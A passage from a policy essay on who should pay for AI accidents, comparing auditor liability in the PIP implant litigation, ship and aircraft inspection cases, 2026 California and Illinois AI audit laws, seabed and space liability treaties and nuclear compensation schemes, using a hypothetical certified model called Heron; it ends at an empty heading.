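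In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of checking, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. It rejected September 2006 as the start of TÜV's responsibility, because the low purchases of approved gel could have justified an unannounced visit before then. But it also objected to a judgment that made TÜV responsible from April 2001. The court pointed out in *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) that the judges who chose that date had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A woman who received her implants before that audit may therefore have no claim against TÜV, even if they contained the industrial gel.

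TÜV has always said that it could not have detected the fraud with the powers the law gave notified bodies. This is a good defence for the hidden gel but a weaker one for the accounts, which contained the warning sign. The EU court did not require inspectors to read business records, but the French judges answered that the auditors had access to the accounts. An inspector can therefore be liable for missing something that it had no general duty to look for, if it had access to the evidence.

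### What the victims received

The Toulon court ordered the first large payments, which were provisional, in January 2017. TÜV was to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, or €60 million in total, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2021, the Aix court upheld the orders for 13,456 women, worth about €40 million. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the implant model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

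Courts awarded more once they had assessed each woman's injuries. Thirteen victims won an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024, Implant Register reported an order to pay more than €10 million to 605 women, most of them probably British, or about €16,500 each. The other 714 plaintiffs in that case got nothing.

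No public total of TÜV's payments appears to exist. If all 400,000 women received €16,500, TÜV would owe €6.6 billion, more than twice its annual revenue. Many victims got far more by suing TÜV than PIP's insurer could have paid them, but some waited over a decade, and TÜV could not have compensated everyone.

The EU responded by making the inspector's duties more specific. Since 2021, notified bodies have had to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. The stricter rules also slowed certification, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines because inspectors could not recertify existing devices in time. This delay is not evidence that fear of lawsuits made the inspectors too cautious.

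### Ship and aircraft inspectors

Shipowners also choose and pay the private inspectors that certify their ships. The Italian inspector RINA had certified the Erika, a badly corroded tanker that broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and made it jointly liable with other defendants for about €200 million. RINA argued that it shared the immunity of Malta, where the ship was registered, but the judges held that it had given up any immunity by taking part in the case.

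Spain lost a similar case in New York against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the Prestige, a tanker that broke up off Spain's coast in November 2002. A trial judge ruled that the inspector owed Spain no duty of care. In 2012, an appeal court did not decide that question. It held that Spain had not proved recklessness, even if recklessness were enough to make the inspector liable.

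American judges have also worried about the size of such claims. In a 1993 case, a shipowner who had paid $85,000 for an inspection sought $264 million after the ship sank. The mismatch between fee and claim could be larger for an AI inspector that charged $1 million to evaluate Heron, since the accident in that example caused $30 billion in damage.

Government inspectors have more protection in the United States. In 1973, a fire broke out on a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 near Paris and killed more than 120 people. Their families and the airline blamed American officials for certifying the aircraft without properly checking that a toilet waste bin could contain a fire. In 1984, the Supreme Court rejected the claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* because the regulator had decided to rely on spot checks, and federal law bars lawsuits over that sort of policy choice.

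The court explained a limit to this protection four years later in *Berkovitz v. United States*. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the regulations required. The court let the case continue, because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory rule.

### What makes an inspector liable

An inspector's liability depends most on what it was required to do. If the rules required a particular test and the inspector left it out, as in Berkovitz, it has little defence. If the rules let it choose which tests to run, victims will have to prove that its choice was careless, and against a government inspector even that may not be enough. The inspector that certified Heron would have little defence, since its own manual required the test it left out.

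Warning signs can extend an inspector's duty. An AI inspector might not normally examine a developer's electricity bills or computing contracts. But if it had those documents and they showed far more computing than the developer had reported using for training, the developer might be hiding a model or some of the training that went into one. The gap would be similar to PIP's missing gel, and on the French judges' reasoning, the inspector would have to investigate before renewing the certificate.

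Whether victims relied on a certificate seems to matter less when certification is compulsory. Few of the women had probably heard of TÜV, but they could not have bought the implants without its certificate. When certification is voluntary, victims may have to show that it influenced them. In 1969, for example, a California court let a woman sue a magazine publisher over shoes she had slipped in, because she said she had bought them partly for the magazine's seal of approval. A hospital that chose Heron because of its certificate could make a similar argument, but a patient who had never heard of the model could not.

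Public status protects an inspector more reliably than any of these, although Erika shows that a private company cannot always claim a state's protection. If the oversight body hired private laboratories to run its tests, victims might sue them while the body remained immune. The laboratories would probably want the body to promise to cover their losses. Member states could then still pay for the accident, through a contract that few of them had noticed.

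### What California and Illinois have decided

Two American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue an auditor or gives auditors immunity.

The governor approved California's SB 813 on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It creates a system for designating expert auditors, but developers do not have to use them. The state can suspend or end an auditor's designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a failure to follow standards.

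The bill's first AI draft offered developers much stronger protection, which Pillsbury, a law firm, called a "certification shield". A certificate valid when the injury happened would have been a defence to a claim for damages. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. The signed text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

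Under the first draft, Heron's developer could have used the certificate to defeat the hospital's claim. Under the signed law, the developer could offer a favourable audit as evidence of care, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had skipped a test. The hospital could also use an unfavourable audit if the developer had ignored its findings.

A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. They must stay independent of the developer, report any important matters they could not assess and keep records for ten years. Auditors who break these rules face removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The records may be more useful to victims than these penalties, because they could help prove what the auditor knew.

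Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require them of frontier developers. From 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including those for its own safety plan, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, so its role resembles TÜV's at PIP.

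The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It does not protect a developer that passes an audit from victims' claims, and it preserves any rights victims have under other laws. A victim in either state would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence law, which generally makes it easier to recover for injuries than for purely financial losses.

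Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, just as PIP chose and paid TÜV. The Act forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The auditor has a right to see all the materials it reasonably needs. This right is stronger than TÜV's powers were, and it could make it harder for an auditor to plead ignorance in court.

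### Paying for one kind of mistake

An inspector can err by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. Suppose a wrongful approval causes $10 billion in harm, while a wrongful refusal costs developers and users $200 million. The inspector spends $1 million testing each of three models and estimates the chance that each is dangerous. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm if approved | Expected loss if refused | Better decision |
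|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $200 million | Approve |
| 1% | $100 million | $198 million | Approve |
| 5% | $500 million | $190 million | Refuse |

The best decisions would leave an expected loss of $300 million. If the inspector had to pay for wrongful approvals but not for wrongful refusals, it would save money by refusing all three models, and the expected loss would rise to $588 million. If it paid for neither mistake, it could save itself $3 million by skipping the tests and approve everything, which would bring the expected loss to $610 million. On these numbers, refusing every model is almost as costly as approving every model untested.

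An inspector that paid for both mistakes in full would make the right decisions, but it could not afford a $10 billion accident. It might instead pay 1 per cent of each loss, which is $100 million for a wrongful approval and $2 million for a wrongful refusal. If it tested the models, it would still approve the first two and refuse the third. But testing would reduce its expected payments by only about $2.9 million, slightly less than the tests cost, so it would have a small financial reason to skip them.

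Liability for specific breaches avoids much of this trouble. If the inspector pays only when it omits a required test, it has a strong reason to run the test and no financial reason to refuse a model that passes. But it may then do only what the rules require, as TÜV might have done if the law had never required it to follow up warning signs. The rules should therefore require the inspector to investigate evidence of danger. Courts may still use hindsight to judge whether it met that duty, so it would have some reason to refuse models too often.

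Inspectors are also motivated by more than money. An international body's staff would not pay damages themselves, but people would blame them for a disaster, and few would notice the benefits lost if they kept a safe model off the market. This might make them too cautious even without liability. Dependence on developers' fees could make them too lenient, and it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

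### Profits lost to a mistaken pause

Developers would argue that the body should pay for its unnecessary pauses as well as its wrongful approvals. In the example, this liability would give the body a reason to approve the first two models. It might also persuade states with large AI industries to join, because their companies would have some protection from biased or careless decisions.

But a developer's lost profits can be much larger than the total loss to society. If customers buy from a rival during the pause, the rival gains the sales that the developer loses. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the developer $1 billion in profit, while the total loss to society is still $200 million. If the inspector had to cover both that profit and the full harm from accidents, refusing the third model would cost it an expected $950 million and approving it $500 million, so it would approve a model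 that it ought to refuse.

Courts have been wary of similar claims against merger regulators. The European Commission blocked Schneider Electric's merger with Legrand in 2001, and judges later found serious errors in its decision. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion, but in 2009 the EU's highest court awarded it only some of the costs of a second review. The delivery company UPS sought a similar sum after the Commission wrongly blocked its purchase of TNT. The EU's General Court rejected the claim in 2022, partly because UPS had not shown that the deal would have gone ahead under a fair procedure.

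A developer whose training run was paused would have the same difficulty. It would need to prove that the body would have allowed the run had the body followed its own rules, and then estimate the profit from a model that did not yet exist.

Reversing a mistaken pause quickly would be a better remedy. A pause could expire after 30 days unless the body renewed it with written reasons, and the developer could appeal at once to the tribunal that hears victims' claims. If the body missed a deadline or ignored its own procedure, it could refund the evaluation fee and pay for computing the developer had rented but could not use. Members could budget for those sums. An honest mistake by the body could still bankrupt a small developer, so the tribunal might need to hear small developers' appeals first.

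Even if the founding treaty ruled out claims against the body for lost profits, a developer might still be able to sue the member state that enforced the pause, either in that state's courts or under an investment treaty that protects foreign companies. States would then have a reason to delay enforcing a pause until their lawyers had assessed the risk. The founding treaty would need to bar such claims against members too, at least when they had followed a valid order.

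## Seabed and space treaties that divide liability in advance

French and German judges spent more than a decade deciding who should pay for PIP's breast implants, partly because no law had clearly settled the inspector's liability beforehand. Two treaties try to settle liability before an accident happens. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides liability for deep-sea mining between the mining company, the state that sponsors it and the international organisation that regulates it. Each pays only for its own failures. The Space Liability Convention makes states pay for damage from their rockets and satellites. If an international organisation launched the object and doesn't pay, its members must pay instead.

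If applied to an AI accident, the seabed rules would leave many victims uncompensated. The space rules could provide full compensation, but would require much more of governments.

### Three parties on the ocean floor

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national territories, which the Law of the Sea Convention treats as the common heritage of humankind. It has 172 members, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). A company can work there only with a contract from the Authority and a member state's sponsorship. By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reported. It has not yet allowed anyone to mine commercially.

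AI oversight could have a similar structure, with the developer as the contractor, its home state as the sponsor, and the oversight body as the regulator.

Annex III, Article 22 of the convention makes the contractor liable for damage from its wrongful acts, and the Authority liable for damage from its own. Each party's liability takes account of the other's contribution to the damage. Liability is uncapped and covers "the actual amount of damage", but it requires a wrongful act. If a contractor followed every rule and its sediment still ruined a fishery, the fishing fleet could not recover its losses under Article 22.

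The Authority is immune in national courts, but states and contractors can bring claims against it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Haiti's cholera victims had no such court. A fishing company without a mining contract would still normally need its government to bring a claim there.

The chamber received its first contested cases in 2026, from two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The parent company had announced that it would mine through an American subsidiary, after President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Authority then began investigating whether its contractors had broken their obligations, and the two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources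 (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, sued.

In July, the chamber let the inquiry continue (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026), but it unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI information about the procedure (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). Under the convention, the chamber may not replace the Authority's judgement with its own. A tribunal for AI could likewise correct an unfair procedure behind a pause order without deciding which models are safe.

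### What a sponsoring state owes

NORI had also prompted the chamber's main ruling on liability. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor the company but worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. The Authority asked the chamber how far a sponsor's liability went. The chamber answered in an advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

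Article 139 of the convention requires a sponsor to ensure that its contractor obeys the rules, but exempts the sponsor from liability if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures". The chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. The sponsor must have suitable laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract lasts. A private agreement with the company is not enough, because outsiders might be unable to see or enforce it. By that standard, a government would not be exempt if it relied only on a voluntary accord with AI developers, like the one signed at the White House in September.

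A claimant must prove that the sponsor failed in its duty and that this failure caused the damage. The chamber refused to presume causation. It also rejected some states' argument that a sponsor should cover whatever its contractor could not pay, finding that the convention did not allow for this.

When two states sponsor the same contractor, they are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from either. The contractor and its sponsor do not share liability in this way.

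Rich and poor sponsors face the same liability rules. The chamber warned that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up in poor ones to escape strict supervision. It accepted that states with greater technical ability may have to take stricter precautions. An AI treaty would also need uniform liability rules, to keep developers from moving to the least demanding member state.

The chamber acknowledged that these rules leave gaps. If the sponsor was careful and the contractor can't pay in full, nobody owes the rest. The same is true if the sponsor was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. General international law does not fill these gaps, so the chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

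### A compensation fund in square brackets

Fifteen years later, the fund still does not exist. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) contains three regulations that would create it, but they are in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on.

Under the draft, each contractor would pay a one-time contribution after the Authority approved its plan, and then an annual levy. Later rules would set the amounts, the fund's minimum size, the standard of proof and who may claim. Wang, Wang and Pan's *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area* describes the 2025 draft as significant progress over the 2019 draft. But liability and environmental compensation were still unresolved after the Authority's council met in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In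 2026* (2026). The July session ended without any mining rules.

The wording may also create a new gap. The fund would pay when a contractor "does not meet its liability in full" and the sponsor is not liable. Read literally, this could exclude victims whenever the sponsor is liable, even if the sponsor owes compensation for only a small part of the damage or has no money. The drafters could fix this by letting the fund pay any amount that victims failed to collect.

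*ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that African states have opposed using shared mining income to repair environmental damage because they think contractors should pay. Countries without frontier AI developers could make the same objection to an AI fund financed from members' dues.

The delay has done little harm so far because commercial mining has not started. AI models are already widely used, so if an oversight body certified them while its members were still negotiating a fund, victims would be exposed to the gap from the first day. But the body could also immediately start collecting a levy from developers that already had revenue.

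### How the Authority pays its costs

The Authority avoided the start-up problem that an AI body would face because the UN's regular budget paid its administrative costs until the end of 1997. Since then, members have paid dues on a scale based on the UN's, and they must keep paying until the Authority has enough income from other sources. Contractors pay an application fee and an annual charge for the cost of supervising them. The first mining revenue would go towards the Authority's operating costs and compensation for developing countries that lose income because of seabed mining.

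This works because the Authority is small, with a recent budget of somewhat more than $10 million a year. It could not pay for a major accident. A $1 billion award would equal several decades of its budget, and under Article 174 of the convention, member states are not liable for its debts. That provision appears in an article on borrowing, so a claimant might argue that it covers only loans. But the default rule, under which members do not pay for an organisation's wrongdoing, would probably still protect them.

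### Joint liability for space accidents

The space treaty reverses that rule. Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. This liability is strict and has no cap. Fault matters only for damage elsewhere, such as a collision between two satellites.

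The term "launching state" includes a state that launches an object, one that pays another to launch it, and one whose territory or facility is used for the launch. If several states take part, they are jointly and severally liable. A state that pays the whole claim can seek reimbursement from the others.

Article XXII extends these rules to international organisations that carry out space activities and accept the convention, as the European Space Agency has done. If such an organisation is liable, its members that have joined the convention are liable too. The claimant state must first bring its claim to the organisation. If the organisation has not paid six months after the amount was agreed or determined, the state can demand the money from those members.

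The six months therefore start late. The two sides have a year to negotiate before either can ask for a claims commission. Appointing its three members can take another six months if the two sides cannot agree on a chairman, and the commission then has a year to decide. With the final six months, victims might wait three years after their government filed the claim. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that, and otherwise it is a recommendation.

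The best-known claim arose after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, crashed in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Nobody has tested the rule on members' liability with a claim anywhere near as large as an AI catastrophe could produce.

### The Heron accident under both treaties

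Suppose Heron, the certified model in the earlier example, causes a smaller accident with $10 billion in damage, all of it outside country A, where the developer is based. The developer can pay $4 billion and the oversight body $0.2 billion. A tribunal finds the developer 60 per cent at fault for building a dangerous model, the body 30 per cent for leaving out a required test, and country A 10 per cent for careless supervision. These figures are invented. The division by percentages is too, because the Law of the Sea Convention has no formula for calculating shares.

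Under the seabed rules, the developer owes $6 billion and pays $4 billion. The body owes $3 billion and pays $0.2 billion, and its members owe nothing. Country A pays the full $1 billion it owes. Victims bear the remaining $4.8 billion in losses.

Suppose instead that A supervised the developer carefully, so that the developer is 70 per cent at fault and A owes nothing. Victims would then lose $5.8 billion without a fund. A fund with $2 billion, on the terms in the draft seabed regulations, would reduce the loss to $3.8 billion. The fund could not cover the body's unpaid share, because it pays only what contractors owe.

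To apply the space rules, an AI treaty would have to treat country A as the launching state and certification as taking part in the launch. The second rule would be new, because under the Space Liability Convention an organisation that only approves a satellite is not a launching state. With both rules, A and the body would be jointly liable for the whole $10 billion. Suppose the victims' governments collect $7 billion from A, which must cover its developer's share as well as its own, and claim $3 billion from the body. The body pays $0.2 billion, and after six months its members pay the other $2.8 billion. A recovers $4 billion from the developer under A's own law.

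| Who bears the cost | Seabed rules, A careless | Seabed rules, A careful, $2 billion fund | Space rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Oversight body | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Country A | $1 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| The body's members | $0 | $0 | $2.8 billion |
| Compensation fund | $0 | $2 billion | None |
| Victims | $4.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $0 |

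Read literally, the draft gives victims less if A was careless, because they would gain $1 billion from A but lose $2 billion from the fund.

The treaties differ most when nobody did anything wrong. If the developer, the body and A had all followed the rules, and no known test could have found Heron's flaw, victims would receive nothing under the seabed rules. The draft fund would probably not help, because it would have no unpaid liability to cover. Under the space rules, victims could still claim the full $10 billion.

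The claimants would be paid in full only if governments honoured their debts. If the body's members refused to pay, the claimants could return to A for the unpaid $2.8 billion, but a powerful state could reject a recommended award. The space rules also exclude the launching state's own nationals, so if Heron had harmed people in A, they would have had to rely on A's law.

### Why states accepted these terms

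The seabed terms are easy for governments to accept because a state that passes and enforces proper laws faces little risk of liability, even if its contractor causes a disaster. Nauru and Tonga could therefore sponsor companies whose accidents they could never have paid for. Stricter terms might have restricted sponsorship to rich countries, although the convention was partly meant to let developing countries share in seabed mining.

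It is more surprising that states accepted unlimited liability for space accidents, but the circumstances in 1972 probably helped. Only a few states could launch anything, and governments ran nearly all the launches, so they were paying for their own accidents instead of a private company's. They expected damage on the ground to be rare and local. Every other country gained protection at almost no cost. Most of the states concerned had also accepted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which already made them liable for damage from objects they launched.

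The United States, Russia and China are all members of the convention, so they have already accepted unlimited state liability for one dangerous technology. Some members also pass on part of the cost. Britain, for example, requires licensed space operators to reimburse the government for claims, up to a limit.

### Whether they would accept them for AI

Private companies train most frontier models, and those models could do much more damage than a falling satellite. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that a catastrophic AI accident could exceed any single state's capacity to respond. Tran also asks what would justify using public money to insure private technological risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines. Governments could answer that they also tax AI companies and decide whether to let them operate, but they would still be promising to pay for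 accidents that a company's engineers could have prevented.

The responsible state would also be harder to identify. Investigators can usually trace a satellite to its launch, but a developer might train a model in one country and release it from another, and customers might modify it in a third. If hosting a data centre counted as taking part, as hosting a launch site does, countries with many data centres could owe billions for damage caused by models they had never examined. A treaty could limit this by making only the developer's home state liable, but developers would then have a reason to move to a state that could not pay.

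The United States would probably refuse either set of terms at present, given its opposition to international AI regulation. It has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and it is now creating its own permit process for mining in international waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Metals Company's plan to use that process shows how a company can try to avoid an international regulator with the help of one powerful non-member, and an American AI developer could try the same without relocating.

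Joint liability could also discourage smaller states, which already have a reason to free-ride on dues, from joining the oversight body. In the Heron example, claimants could demand the whole $2.8 billion from any one member, and would probably choose one that was rich and law-abiding. Germany, for example, might have to pay everything and then spend years trying to recover the other members' shares.

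Members would more readily accept liability limited to a share of the damages equal to their share of the budget. On the UN scale, Germany would owe about $160 million of the $2.8 billion, and a country paying the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would owe $28,000. Victims would bear the risk of non-payment, and would go without nearly $1.2 billion if the United States and China were members and refused to pay. They would still collect more than under the seabed rules, and each member would have a financial reason to fund the inspectors adequately.

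The founders should put any such duty in the body's own treaty. The space rules make a member liable only if it has also joined the liability convention, so a state could help run an organisation without guaranteeing its debts. The founders should also consider capping the total liability. The Seabed Disputes Chamber noted in 2011 that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with such limits. A finance ministry could budget for a capped sum much more easily than for the open-ended duty in the space treaty.

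## Nuclear accident compensation as a model for AI

Nuclear power has capped liability, which the space treaty lacks. The company that runs a plant must pay for an accident regardless of who was at fault, usually up to a fixed limit, and governments may then add a limited amount of public money. Several researchers want similar rules for AI developers. The Paris Declaration left open how to deal with large-scale, cross-border damage, and the nuclear system is the most developed answer. It has worked well for small accidents, but the guaranteed sums would cover only part of a disaster like Fukushima, and safety inspectors pay nothing.

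### How nuclear liability works

Suppose a faulty valve makes a reactor release radioactive material over nearby farms. Under the international conventions, liability is strict, and every claim goes to the plant's operator, a rule called channelling. A farmer doesn't have to find out who made the valve, and the valve maker doesn't need its own insurance against a nuclear disaster.

The operator's liability usually has a cap, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* lists two other common rules. Victims have the same rights whatever their nationality, and only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear their claims.

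Radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure, so the revised Paris Convention gives victims 30 years to claim for injury or death instead of 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. British insurers cannot fully cover the extra 20 years. The government therefore covers those claims itself and charges operators for it, as the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026) explains. Operators took out €960 million of this cover in 2026.

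The Paris Convention and the supplementary Brussels Convention apply mainly in western Europe. Since January 2022, an operator has had to cover at least €700 million, up from about €6 million. If the damage is greater, the operator's government raises the total to €1.2 billion, and the Brussels members jointly add another €300 million. Countries can require more. Germany sets no limit on an operator's liability and requires €2.5 billion of financial security, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

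A separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, has 12 members, including the United States, Japan, India and, since January 2026, Britain. The country where the plant is located must ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or a little over $400 million, is available. All members then contribute to a shared fund, currently SDR 117.9 million, and those with the most nuclear power pay the most. Benin and Montenegro, which have no nuclear power, would together owe about £4,000, and the members are amending the treaty to exempt such countries, according to the UK government (2026).

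### The American system and the cost of Fukushima

The United States relies mainly on its nuclear industry to pay for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site must have $500 million of insurance, which costs the average site about $1.5 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments would cover up to $16.3 billion.

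The owners pay this second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. For damage beyond this layer, Congress must consider whether to provide more money, but the Act doesn't specify an amount or a source, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, therefore overstates the government's obligation when it describes the government as the insurer of that damage.

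The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. Claims and legal costs eventually reached about $71 million, well within the first layer of coverage, and no American accident has reached the second.

Fukushima caused far more damage. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, and payments have continued since. The table compares this sum with the amount each system guarantees.

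| System | Who pays | Total | Share of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels conventions, minimum | Operator, its government, then all members | €1.5 billion | About 2% |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, minimum | Country of the accident, then all members | SDR 417.9 million | Under 1% |
| Price-Anderson, one reactor | Insurers, then all reactor owners | $16.3 billion | 18% |
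| Price-Anderson, three reactors at one site | Insurers, then all reactor owners | $47.8 billion | 53% |

The last row is the closest match, because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima and the American limit would apply to each of them. Japan's law put no cap on the operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover per site, worth less than $2 billion. The Japanese government had to provide public money. Victims therefore benefited much less from the operator's unlimited legal liability than from the government's willingness to pay.

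### Why regulators stay outside the claims

Channelling liability to the operator protects regulators as well as suppliers. Under the Vienna Convention, the IAEA's counterpart to the Paris Convention, no person other than the operator is liable for nuclear damage, and the definition of a person includes states and international organisations. A victim therefore cannot use the convention to claim compensation from a national safety regulator or the IAEA, which also has its own immunity.

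National law can still allow claims against the state. Fukushima evacuees sued the Japanese state for failing to make the operator prepare for a large tsunami. Japan's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2022 because it thought stronger measures would not have prevented the accident. Heron's victims would face the same difficulty in showing that the missing test would have prevented the harm.

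If an AI treaty copied the nuclear rule, the hospital in country B would lose any claim against the oversight body for leaving out Heron's test but gain a simple claim against the developer. This exchange would favor the hospital if the developer and the funds behind it could pay in full, but not if a low cap left most of the damage uncovered. The rule would also remove a financial reason for the oversight body to test carefully, though inspectors have other motives.

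A compromise would keep the oversight body out of the victims' lawsuits but let a compensation fund recover a capped sum from it afterwards. The hospital would then have only one defendant to sue, and the fund and the oversight body, which could both afford lawyers, would resolve the dispute over the missing test between themselves.

### Proposals for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the nuclear model most closely. Under its proposal, frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance.

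Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk in advance. Finally, insurers inspect the companies they cover. American nuclear insurers send specialised engineers into plants, and members of the industry's mutual insurer must join a self-regulating body that does its own inspections. When one power company ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

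AI insurers might be less vigilant than Trout expects. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage would still want to prevent a $50 billion accident, but it would have no direct financial interest in reducing the damage above $1 billion.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants tougher liability without compulsory insurance. Its model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable, with no cap, when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) introduced the bill in July. The institute's main argument is that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

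An accident that killed 99 people and caused $900 million in damage without disrupting infrastructure would fall below this threshold, so the victims would have to prove fault. The bill contains no state fund, so victims could collect only from the liable developers' assets and any insurance they had chosen to buy. The bill could help foreigners, however. Read literally, it covers harm abroad if the model was available in the state that passed the law. The hospital in country B might therefore be able to sue there, although American judges might resist that reading.

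Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, oppose a general move to strict liability. They think it would punish innovation and avoid the hard question of how to handle unforeseeable harm. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but some AI systems behave in ways that even their developers can't predict. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would therefore keep ordinary liability, with a small amendment, and add guarantee schemes like those that protect bank deposits. AI companies would fund all or part of these schemes, and victims could claim from them when a lawsuit would be hopeless, uncertain or too expensive.

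Tran looks at compensation across borders but does not propose a particular institution. One of Tran's models is the no-fault scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme. Even in countries with weak courts, people could claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. A similar scheme would spare Heron's victims in countries C and D a foreign lawsuit.

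### Caps, public money and exemptions

The proposals differ most clearly on liability caps. Trout considers a cap necessary to keep insurance affordable, and doubts that raising it far above, for example, $200 billion would make developers more careful, expecting them to do less instead. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to bear the whole cost because their activity creates the risk.

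Trout expects the state to cover losses that insurers can't. Erdélyi and Erdélyi allow for some state funding. Tran is more sceptical, because a state-backed scheme could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers bear the losses. Tran finds that few scholars would have the state pay for everything, unless it was deeply involved in the risky activity, for example by deploying the AI itself.

Trout's exclusive liability rule would protect everyone except the developer from liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts companies that use or resell a model, cloud providers, suppliers of evaluation tools, universities and ordinary users, but only from claims under the bill. A victim could still sue a careless private auditor for negligence, as the women with PIP implants sued TÜV. Trout's rule would probably protect that auditor from such a suit.

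Channelling liability has been controversial even for nuclear power. According to Tran, Germany and Austria objected during the Paris negotiations that it would let careless suppliers escape liability. AI adds the problem of deciding who the operator is. The company closest to the victim may be a small firm that adapted another company's model and could not pay for a large accident. The original developer is more likely to be able to pay, but it may know little about how the small firm used its model.

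### What insurers cover now

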